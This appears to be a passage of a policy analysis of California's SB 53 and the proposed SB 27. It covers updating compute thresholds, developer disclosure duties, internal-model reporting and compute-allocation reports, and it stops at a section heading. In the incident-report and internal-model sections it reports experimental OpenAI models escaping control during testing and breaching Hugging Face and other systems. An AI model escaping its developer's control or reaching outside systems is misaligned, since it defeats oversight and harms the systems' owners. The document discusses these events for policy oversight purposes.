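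The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says this change and several other late amendments were made "to address opposition concerns". The others dropped a requirement for outside audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not record which opponents objected to rulemaking, or why. At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Senator Wiener listed the change among several others. The change looks more like one concession in a package than a deliberate judgment that agencies should not set thresholds.

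The main loss was speed, because a regulation could have been in force on 1 January 2027, the day CDT's first recommendations are due. If the legislature acts on those recommendations in its 2027 session, the new definition will ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028. Legislators can make a bill effective immediately, but that takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Rulemaking also takes time, because California agencies generally have to publish the proposed text, allow at least 45 days for comments and respond to them. But an agency could do all that in the year before the deadline, and it would not need a legislative majority for each change.

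The two agencies differ less in expertise. The Department of Justice planned to hire eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, who would have handled incident reports and enforcement as well as the definition. That is probably still more capacity than CDT has for this work. The Attorney General would also have had to justify a threshold set by regulation in enough detail to survive a lawsuit. CDT's recommendations don't change anyone's legal duties, so developers have little reason to sue over them, and weak reasoning may go unchallenged.

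The argument for the final version is that a new threshold decides which companies face penalties, and legislators who vote on it have to answer for the result. Under the July draft, the Attorney General would have decided which companies the law covered and then sued the ones that broke it. But legislators can also do nothing, and few voters are likely to notice that the definition of a frontier model is out of date. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of SB 53 depends partly on whether California keeps updating the definition. The foundation is a libertarian think tank that considered SB 1047 heavy-handed, so supporters of regulation are not the only ones who make this point.

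A statute can combine these arrangements. It could let an agency move the compute threshold by regulation within a fixed range, say from 10^25 to 10^27, and require a recommendation for any change outside that range. Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can also issue an alert about a model that may pose systemic risk, even if the model falls below the numerical thresholds. The panel can issue an alert at any time of year, whereas CDT reports annually.

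California legislators introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25, more than three weeks before the deadline for CDT's first report.

### Other bodies that could report

Several other bodies report to California's government on AI, or would have under bills that failed. The table compares them with CDT and with arrangements elsewhere.

| Report | Access to private information | Who does the work | Subject |
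|---|---|---|---|
| CDT's annual report | None by right | A few technology department staff | Three definitions |
| OES's annual summary | Incident reports and internal-risk summaries | Emergency services staff | Incidents |
| Attorney General's annual summary | Reports from employees | Department of Justice staff | Employees' warnings |
| SB 69 report (not enacted) | No new power to demand it | 28 planned posts, plus consultants | AI law and policy |
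| New York office's annual report | Probably, through developers' filings | A new office in a financial regulator | Large frontier developers |
| Review under Executive Order N-9-26 | No power to demand it | A state agency and four outside experts | Changes to safety law |
| Temporary task forces | Usually none | Legislators, officials and appointees | Government use, jobs and regulation |

OES has better information than any other California agency because it receives developers' confidential filings. Large developers send their internal-use summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The legislature expected this work to cost perhaps the low millions of dollars a year, several times CDT's share. But OES's anonymized annual report only has to cover incidents, and OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or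 national security. With so few frontier developers, almost any detail could identify one, so the report may contain little more than counts.

The internal-use summaries would contain more information about progress, but the report doesn't have to include them. OES may share incident reports with the legislature or relevant state departments, so CDT could ask for those. The committee's list of what OES may share includes incident reports and employees' reports, but not the internal-use summaries.

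The Attorney General's annual report will summarize what employees disclose under SB 53's whistleblower provisions, again without names. The provisions protect only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The disclosure must concern a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's disclosure rules. An engineer who notices that AI now does most of a laboratory's research might not be protected, because the engineer's job may not include those duties and the change may not yet pose such a danger.

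State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 69 would have dealt with the shortage of expertise by requiring the Attorney General to designate a team for AI, hire or train legal and technical specialists, and work with universities, civil rights groups and other agencies, including CDT. The Department of Justice expected to need 28 positions and $7 million a year, and said it could not start without new money, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). Two policy committees had passed the bill with no votes against it. CalMatters' *SB 69* records that the appropriations committee then held it on 29 August 2025. The most likely reason is the cost. A week later, the September amendments removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power under SB 53, which the new staff might have helped carry out.

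SB 69, which did not pass, would have had the Attorney General publish an annual report describing the program, key developments in AI law and policy, and recommendations for more oversight. This would not have been a progress report in the sense used here, because the bill did not require an account of what AI systems could do, though a technically skilled team might have added one.

New York's RAISE Act goes further toward a specialized body. It created an office within the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, to assess large frontier developers and report every year. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she presented the office as a source of oversight and transparency and did not describe it as a way to measure AI progress. If the office receives developers' incident reports, it will know more than CDT does. *Regulates Certain Large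 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the California Attorney General's February summary of a ballot initiative, describes a more ambitious proposal to create a seven-member expert commission. Companies would have to notify the commission before expanding an AI system's capabilities, so it would learn about progress in advance.

Many states have preferred short-term task forces, which cost little and can bring in outsiders. The Kansas Health Institute (2026) compiled a table of them in February 2026 that includes bodies proposed or created in Alaska, Connecticut, Guam, Hawaii, Illinois and Kentucky. Their subjects tend to be broad and include government use of AI, employment, privacy, education and possible legislation. Hawaii's proposed council would examine "the current state of artificial intelligence", but only together with its likely effect on the state's labor market. Guam's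 task force must file several "progress reports" on its own work, not on progress in AI.

Where the institute describes these bodies' authority, none can make or enforce rules, and the table lists no power to demand information from developers. Fixed dates also cause problems. Alaska's resolution was still pending when the institute published its table, after the dates it set for the task force to report (31 January) and to expire (2 February). Guam's task force has up to 20 months from its first meeting to finish, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

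### A review in two months

The review that Governor Newsom ordered in September 2026 was much faster. Executive Order N-9-26 gave the Government Operations Agency 59 days to advise him on the technical feasibility and likely effectiveness of changes to AI safety law. The agency, which is CDT's parent, had to consult OES and national experts and to address at least four proposals:

- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
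- having such organizations' standards govern the checking of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing tests that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases of loss of control.

All four proposals concerned rules. The order did not request an estimate of how capable AI had become, and it gave the agency no power to demand information from developers. OES could contribute what it had learned from confidential filings, within the limits on access. The outside experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. All four have worked on technology policy or governance, and none works for a frontier developer,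 according to the biographies the Governor of California published.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went beyond the governor's four proposals by recommending transparency into automated AI research and baseline standards that the state would set for all AI companies. Those standards would make the definition of a frontier model less important, and therefore CDT's annual report less important too. The transparency recommendation is closer to a request for progress information than anything in CDT's assignment.

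The report also had quick political results. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), and legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 within three weeks of publication. Part of the speed came from Governor Newsom's personal interest. The drawback is that he chose the questions, received the answers and announced them together with an attack on President Trump's AI policy. A legislature can't count on a future governor to order another such review, and this one was due to the governor's office rather than to the legislature. A statute could instead let the chair of a legislative committee require a similar expert review within 60 days after a major incident or a large jump in capability.

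### Reports on general or superhuman AI

No enacted state law appears to order a report on progress toward superhuman AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. California's section 22757.14 mentions neither. Bailey's account of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws describes duties related to safety and incidents, and none of the six task forces above had AGI among its listed subjects. A study requirement in a less prominent state bill could be an exception.

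In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members that "the race is on" to create AGI and that it might not be far away. The committee mentioned the possibility of an AGI that creates its own successor, and noted that some experts doubted whether these "vaguely-defined milestones" were imminent or even attainable. The governor had asked a temporary working group in 2024 to analyze the trajectory of AI capabilities. No statute required that analysis, but it is the closest California has come to commissioning an answer.

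The legislature could add the question to CDT's assignment in a sentence or two. Without using the term AGI, it could require CDT to describe what the most capable models can do, how that changed over the past year, and how much AI research is now done by AI systems. CDT would need more technical staff, and the statute would have to give some of them access to the confidential summaries at OES. Those summaries would be of limited use, because SB 53 requires large developers to summarize any assessments of internal-use risk they make but mostly lets them choose what to measure.

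## Ordering developers to report to the state

A state can reliably learn a developer's internal facts, such as an unreleased model's test scores, only by ordering the developer to report them. SB 53 already requires developers to produce four kinds of document, but the legislature designed them to address catastrophic risk, and they contain little about how fast AI is improving.

### What developers already file in California

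| Document | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model | Everyone, apart from redactions |
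| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | OES |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | OES |

The framework mostly describes procedures. A large developer must explain how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, according to the statutory text quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. It must also explain how it secures the weights of unreleased models and governs its own use of those models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes. Capability thresholds are the closest thing in SB 53 to milestones, but each developer sets its own, and the public may not learn that a model has crossed one until the developer releases that model.

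The California Legislature requires transparency reports to give a model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. They can include all this in the "system card" that companies usually publish with a new model. Latham & Watkins describes the reports as summarizing model capabilities, among other things, but that reading is generous, because a company could probably comply without giving any benchmark scores.

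An incident report gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the National Law Review. A rising number of incidents might suggest that models are becoming harder to control, but SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI has acknowledged 79 incidents, besides the attack on Hugging Face, in which it lost control of models or models got access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Many of the 79 may therefore have fallen outside the duty to report.

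The internal-use summaries come closest to describing developers' most advanced models, but SB 53 sets no minimum number of assessments, so a developer that assesses its models thoroughly will send OES more information than one that rarely assesses them. Neither developer has to report how capable its models are or how much research the models do.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It asks whether regulation centered on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk, which is a fair challenge to SB 53 as a safety law. Disclosure is the right tool for tracking progress, but SB 53 requires developers to disclose too few of the relevant facts.

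### New York and Illinois

As AEI describes them, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law share SB 53's core duties. The clearest difference is that they require incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A developer may not yet understand an incident after three days, so the quicker report is likely to be less detailed. A drafter can get both speed and detail by requiring a short notice within 72 hours and a full account later.

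The recipients differ too. The office that New York created in its financial regulator has to assess large frontier developers, so it has more reason than OES to learn about each company. Illinois also requires outside audits. An auditor may see a good deal inside a company, but an audit compares the company's conduct with a standard, so its result could be the same whether the company's models improved slowly or quickly that year.

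The ownership filings that New York and Illinois require of large developers could modestly help an agency notice when a company moves research into an affiliate whose computing would otherwise be missing from the company's reports.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers can use their newest models before anyone else does. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, starts using it for research that month and releases it in July. Its SB 53 transparency report is due in July. By then the company may already be using a better model that the first one helped build, leaving the public record a generation behind.

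The delay before release matters most for AI research automation, because that work happens on the company's own computers. A model that is too expensive to sell or too dangerous to release can still write code and run experiments for its developer. If AI research began to accelerate sharply, the evidence would appear first in these models and in the work of the people using them, and only months later in released products.

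Unreleased models can also do harm. Focal News reports that the state is suing OpenAI over experimental models that, according to Attorney General Rob Bonta, escaped the company's control during testing and breached Hugging Face and other systems.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed closing the gap by requiring developers to make a model public before they use it for their own AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, understands the motive but fears that the incentives would be too perverse. A company might release a model before it had finished testing, just so it could use the model in its own research. A duty to report on internal models would reveal much of the same information without creating that incentive.

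California could impose such a duty with a small amendment. SB 53 already requires frameworks to cover the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". If the legislature also required a transparency report when a company starts using a model extensively internally, the report on the model in the example would be due in January. The legislature would have to define "extensively", perhaps by how much computing the company uses to run the model for its own staff. It would also have to require capability measures in the report, since an earlier report covering only languages and intended uses would be of little help.

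### What SB 27 would require

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 goes much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, list three main subjects for the frontier visibility reports:

- the capabilities of the developer's frontier models;
- surveys of employees, including how much AI speeds up their work, an effect that researchers call "uplift";
- the division of the developer's computing resources.

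The writers belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors. Their account of the computing requirement matches the press coverage. Newsweek says developers would have to break down their computing use by risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers.

Only "very large frontier developers" would have to report, and their reports would be public and monthly. The category is based on research spending and would include five companies, Becker says, according to Focal News. Independent evaluators would eventually verify the reports. SB 27 defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it, whether or not the developer has released it, so the section on capabilities should cover unreleased models too.

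The three subjects are more useful together. Computing measures the effort put into research, the surveys measure how much AI helps the researchers, and the capability results measure the progress that follows. Suppose that over six months a company's research computing rises by 20%, its models' monthly gains double, and the share of time its engineers say AI saves them rises from a quarter to half. The extra computing is unlikely to explain the doubling by itself, and AI help becomes a plausible cause. If the engineers had reported no change, a reader would look first for a new training method or better data. This reasoning assumes that surveys and compute shares are reasonably good measures, which is open to doubt.

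SB 27 also has stronger penalties than SB 53, whose maximum is $1 million per violation. Under SB 27, the Attorney General could seek up to the greater of $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, for each violation and each day, though the bill leaves the percentage blank. Lifland and colleagues worry that even this may be too weak. A daily penalty suits periodic reports because the amount owed grows for as long as a developer withholds one.

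The bill settles some of the questions that any reporting requirement raises and leaves others to the developers. Another state might reasonably choose differently.

### Fixed dates or trigger events

When developers report on fixed dates, a legislature can compare each month's report with the last, and a missing report is easy to notice. Developers also can't put off a report by arguing that nothing reportable has happened. But little may change in a month, and staff at the company and the agency may come to treat the reports as routine. Monthly computing figures will also rise and fall as large training runs start and finish, so averages over several months are more useful.

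The report should cover all the computing a company used during the period. If it describes only how the company was using its chips on the last day of the month, the company can move research jobs to the day before. Long runs of nearly identical text or frequent corrections after publication would be signs that fixed-date reporting was failing.

A report triggered by an event arrives when there is something to learn and requires no work in quiet periods. But the developer usually decides whether the event has occurred, and an agency that receives no report can't tell whether the company had nothing to report or is evading the requirement. If the requirement failed, the agency would hear nothing for a long time, and then the company would release a far more capable model that it had evidently been using for some time. A drafter can reduce this problem by requiring a company officer to confirm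 at regular intervals that no reportable event took place, because a false confirmation is much easier to punish than a failure to report.

The case for fixed dates is stronger for progress reports, because the legislature wants to know the pace of change, which can only be calculated from at least two measurements a known time apart. Even with monthly reports, the state could learn of a sudden advance several weeks late. The best design is probably a regular report plus a prompt notice when a developer first uses a new frontier model extensively in its own research.

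### Public, confidential or redacted

If a report is published, far more people can read it than any agency employs. Outside researchers can compare a company's figures with its product releases and spending on data centres. Employees can check the published account against what they know, and some can report a falsehood to the authorities. CDT could also use a public report in its annual review.

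Publishing the reports could make them less candid, as well as expose trade secrets. Lawyers will review every sentence of a public document, and the company may remove anything that a reporter or a plaintiff could quote. Surveys are especially vulnerable, because employees who know that their answers will make the news may change what they say. Publication might also speed up the race that worries the legislature, since a company that sees a rival's uplift double may move more of its own computing into research. But it could ease the pressure to race if companies currently overestimate how fast their rivals are going. There is little evidence on which effect would be larger.

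Confidential filing allows more detail. A developer can describe an unreleased model to an agency without alerting competitors, and it can admit to problems earlier. The major weakness of confidential filing is that it can fail unnoticed. If a developer sends vague summaries and nobody at the agency asks questions, the legislature may find out only after an accident. A statute can make such failures more visible without revealing secrets by requiring the agency to publish how many filings it received, how many it sent back for more information, and how many arrived late.

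The value of redaction as a compromise depends on who decides what to redact, and under SB 53 the developer decides. Two warning signs would be redactions that grow from one report to the next and the redaction of a figure that a company had published for months, since companies have most reason to hide a number when it has changed. A drafter can list a few items that developers may never redact and require them to give the agency the full text of everything else.

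SB 27's choice of public reports makes sense for the main figures, because rounded percentages showing how a developer divides its computing give rivals fairly little to copy. Details of individual projects and unreleased models carry more commercial and security risk and belong in a confidential annex. Survey results could be published as company-wide averages, while an outside firm holds the individual answers so that managers can't read them. The legislature should also name which of its staff may read the annex. Otherwise the legislature won't be able to read it, which is roughly the situation today with the internal-use summaries at OES.

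### Raw figures or developers' summaries

Raw figures give developers less room to shape how their work appears. Someone can check a statement like "Research used 62% of our computing in May" and compare it with the figure for April, which isn't possible with "We continued to invest substantially in safety."

But reports can mislead if the law requires too few figures. A company might use 100 units of computing a month, 60 of them for research, and a year later use 200 units a month, 100 of them for research. Its research computing would have grown by two-thirds, but a legislator who saw only that research's share had fallen from 60% to 50% might conclude that the company had slowed down. A law that requires shares should also require totals. If a company's total is too sensitive to publish, the company can report an index instead, with its first month set at 100 and each later month measured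 relative to that.

A developer's summary can explain why the figures changed. If research computing fell in June because a data centre lost power, for example, only the company could easily explain that. Bad summaries tend to use adjectives instead of numbers, give good results more space than bad ones, and repeat paragraphs unchanged from one quarter to the next.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that a developer log every job on its chips in a database, recording who ran it, for how long, on which type of chip and with what code or data. The company would then sort the jobs into categories and publish an estimate of how its computing is divided among them, perhaps every two weeks. It would also explain its method, list any discrepancies that its auditor could not resolve, and state a likely error rate. A legislature should require the error rate too,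 since few corporate reports include one.

They would also have the company describe a sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as doing nothing to make AI more capable. The company would draw the projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it uses. If wrongly classed projects account for 10% of the computing in this class, the chance that at least one appears in 30 independent draws is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If they account for only 2%, the chance falls to about 45%. Such a sample is good at exposing large misstatements but unreliable for small ones, and it works only if the company describes the projects honestly enough for a reader to spot the mistake.

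### One format or each developer's own

SB 27 would let each developer choose how to measure its computing operations. Lifland and colleagues object that a company could pick the method that gives the lowest share for research, and that companies with a wider mix of chips would have more freedom to do so.

Suppose a company does its research on 100 new chips and serves customers with 100 old ones. If it counts operations at one level of numerical precision, each new chip does twice as much work as an old one, and research accounts for 67% of the total. If it credits the new chips with the faster, less precise operations they can also perform, each does four times as much as an old one, and research accounts for 80%. The reported share rises by 13 percentage points even though the company is running the same work on the same chips.

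Categories cause the same trouble. Dean and Larsen give an example of a disclosure with these shares:

| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

A developer would have to fit these six lines under SB 27's three headings. Research and development could be 64% if the company counts only the top line, or 75% if it adds the other research and the customer work that feeds training, and leaves idle chips out of the total. Risk mitigation could be 4% or 8%, depending on whether the checks for misuse count along with the other research. Each version is defensible, so companies could all report honestly and still publish figures that can't be compared.

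Letting developers use their own methods at first still has advantages. They can start sooner, since their existing records won't all fit one template. They also understand their systems better than the state does, and a format written in 2027 may be a poor fit for the chips and training methods of 2029. A consistent private method is enough to show a trend within one company. OpenAI and Anthropic recently published curves of how well their successive models predict text. Mowshowitz points out that the numbers can't be compared between the companies until both test on the same withheld data, but the shapes of the curves are meaningful.

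If companies' separate reporting methods were failing, a company's figures would jump in the month it changed methods, and analysts would be unable to add up a total for the industry. Failures of a common format can be harder to notice. Companies may shift work into whichever category attracts the least attention, so that the reports look tidy but no longer capture the activity that matters most. An agency might detect this from growth in a residual category such as "other".

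Whether developers should use their own measuring methods or common definitions depends on what the legislature plans to do with the reports. If it only wants to see each company's direction, companies can use their own methods for a year or two. If it wants to compare companies, or to limit research computing as SB 27 would, it needs common definitions. These should be in place before any limits start, because a company's measuring method would then affect how much research it may do. The statute could set the categories and let OES publish the counting rules and conversion rates between chips, with updates every year. It should also require a developer that changes its method to recalculate the previous twelve months, so that its figures remain comparable over time.

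### Support, criticism and status

Becker's main argument is that AI is advancing too fast. Its "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it", he said when he and Bonta presented the bill, as White reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside them, said that companies largely neglect basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". This supports requiring reports by law rather than leaving them voluntary, since careful disclosure takes staff time that a company could otherwise spend competing.

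Several people at companies that the bill would probably cover support it. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes that Google will back it. They spoke for themselves, and Wolfe said he was relying on what he had heard about the bills. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed OpenAI's release of its curve and published Anthropic's in return, remarking that "labs rarely share this kind of data". His remark is a good argument for a mandate, but it is not an endorsement of SB 27.

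Most early critics focus on the bill's limits on computing and say little about the reports. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon has mixed feelings about the bill because he distrusts caps based on a share of computing. Mowshowitz himself expects "very good objections" to the key provisions. The sharpest comments on the reports come from people who want the bill to pass. Lifland and colleagues favor the reports but expect them to account for only a small part of the bill's effect, apart from helping to verify compliance with the limits. They complain that independent verification would start too late and that the regulator would have no auditing power until then. Becker says the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided.

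That ranking makes sense for people who want to slow AI down. For a legislature that first wants to know what is happening, the reports may be the most valuable part of SB 27, and they could work without the limits if those proved too controversial or a court blocked them. A bill requiring only the reports would also be easier to defend as a reasonable burden on five very large companies.

In early December 2026, SB 27 was days old and no committee had considered it. Political conditions are favorable, since both Governor Newsom and Governor-elect Becerra back new AI rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), and the Attorney General is a sponsor. The bill's compute cap would start on 1 April 2027, but if SB 27 passes in 2027 without a two-thirds majority, the cap and the duty to report will ordinarily begin only in January 2028.

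Developers could start reporting before then. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies promise regular compute disclosures in the frameworks they already publish under SB 53. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, the Attorney General could penalize a company that broke this promise. The scheme is voluntary, and a company with an alarming trend to report would have the least reason to join.

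## Choosing which developers and models are covered

A law that requires developers to report must specify which developers it covers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. SB 53 selects developers mainly by training compute, and the two December bills keep that method but lower the threshold. Three days before legislators introduced those bills, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 fall below SB 53's threshold.

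### Why laws count training compute

Unlike test scores, a model's training compute is known before training ends, and usually before it starts. Developers can calculate it from the number of chips they have booked, how fast the chips are and how long they will run, then check the total against the planned size of the model and its training data.

Compute has also been a fairly good indicator of capability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) told members that AI progress had come mostly from "scaling", meaning the use of more resources in training. The frontier models at any given time would therefore generally be the ones trained with the most compute.

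This link was already loose in the committee's own examples. The four frontier models it named included R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek built R1 on a model called V3, which it says uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold. Unless R1's later training was enormous, the bill would not have covered a model that the committee cited as frontier.

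### Calculating whether a model is over the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion weights, all active on every token, on 40 trillion tokens. The approximation of 6 × weights × tokens gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

A training run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations is 4% below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses 10% more computing for reinforcement learning, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model because SB 53 adds later training to the original run.

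The date the company became a frontier developer depends on what it planned, because SB 53 covers anyone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing. If the company intended the reinforcement learning from the start, the law applied from the first day of training. If it decided later, the law applied from partway through the extra training, possibly after the company had released an earlier version. An outsider could hardly tell which had happened. The formula is also an approximation, so a company this close to the threshold could argue that it was or wasn't covered. It could also avoid coverage by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

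In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, and the small model picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computing. The definition that the California Department of Technology reproduces doesn't mention the computing used to train the teacher. If a developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations to distill a model from a teacher that took 3 × 10^26, the new model probably counts as 2 × 10^25.

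Work divided between companies can also escape the reporting requirement. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train, and a second company trains it further with another 10^25. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company reached it alone. Probably neither has to report, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used".

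The vetoed SB 1047 addressed part of this problem. According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. It would not have covered the model in this example, because the starting model was too small.

### How a fixed line decays

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed compute threshold because reaching the same capability takes less computation each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C ÷ g^t after t years. With g = 6, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about 15 months. The time needed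 for this tenfold drop depends heavily on the rate of improvement. It would be about 25 months at threefold a year and 12 months at tenfold.

CDT's first report is due 15 months after Newsom signed SB 53. By then, if the estimate of sixfold yearly progress holds, a developer could match a model trained at the 10^26 threshold in September 2025 with about a tenth of the computing. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would roughly restore the level of capability that the legislature originally chose. But if AB 1 takes effect in January 2028, another year of progress will have cut the computing needed for that level to less than 2 × 10^24.

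How much this decay matters depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon, the decay is a serious defect, because equally dangerous models take less and less computing to build. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, the legislature can ignore a model that merely equals last year's best, and a fixed computing threshold works as long as the leading developers keep exceeding it.

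A law that automatically lowers its training-compute threshold each year needs a second test, such as revenue or spending, to keep small developers out. Suppose the threshold started at 10^25 operations and fell by a factor of six each year. After three years it would be about 5 × 10^22. On a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% of full speed and rents for $2 an hour, training at the original threshold would cost about $14 million, while training at the later one would cost about $64,000. The law would then apply to university laboratories and hobbyists.

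### What Anthropic's figures mean for SB 53

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Kaplan wrote that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

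backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figures include reinforcement learning. SB 53's rule about later training therefore doesn't bring these models back in. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public evidence, replied that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the line. He guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it.

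If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and must still publish a framework, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But SB 53's framework, transparency reports and incident reports concern frontier models, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside them. If an Opus model caused a serious accident, SB 53 would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it. The law would also leave out several models that advanced the state of the art, which matters to a legislature that wants to know how fast AI is improving.

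Limiting coverage to models that meet the compute threshold was partly a political choice. According to the committee's 2025 analysis, the late amendments that answered opponents' concerns included "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold", so an earlier version of the bill evidently covered some models below it.

Other developers may have more models above the training-compute threshold. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes his company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he acknowledged that it cannot see their data. Laboratories usually keep their training-compute figures secret for competitive reasons.

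Outsiders can't easily estimate training compute themselves. Nesov first guessed that training the first Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, he revised this to 7.3 × 10^25, based on about 450 billion active weights and 60 training tokens per active weight. His first estimate was about four times the revised one, and it put the models above SB 53's threshold when the revised figure puts them below it. An agency without access to developers' records could make the same mistake.

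McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the attack on Hugging Face unregulated. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did say the attack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. But the reason may have been SB 53's requirement of death or bodily injury rather than compute, and McCandlish has no access to OpenAI's training figures. Pho also reports that Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. If compute was the problem, SB 1047 might not have helped, because its initial compute threshold was also 10^26.

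### Lowering the line to 10^25

According to IT之家, Anthropic described a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it had been recommending 10^25 for large developers, the same threshold as in the December bills. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers and thinks that is reasonable.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would burden small companies and independent developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that the leading models are at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. Large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily, so he thinks the rule could protect them from competition.

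Anthropic's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, weakens the first part of this argument, because some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations. That is less than ten times the proposed line, and some of those models may have been below it. The concern about cost is fair, but how serious it is depends on what developers above the line must do. SB 53 gives frontier developers with revenue below $500 million much lighter duties than large ones. A company that can pay $14 million for a single training run can probably afford a short report, but a monthly survey of its employees would be harder to justify. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the new bills a favor to the big laboratories, and answers that the meaningful restrictions apply only to those laboratories.

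A compute line still has advantages, even for people who accept everything that Anthropic disclosed. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Nesov argues more narrowly that the value of a line depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need about 10^26 operations to match it. His inputs are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. The companies with the most chips can also use efficient methods to train something better than anyone else has.

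These advantages, and the early notice a compute threshold gives, are good reasons to keep it as a first filter, but not to treat everything below it as unimportant.

### Tests based on money

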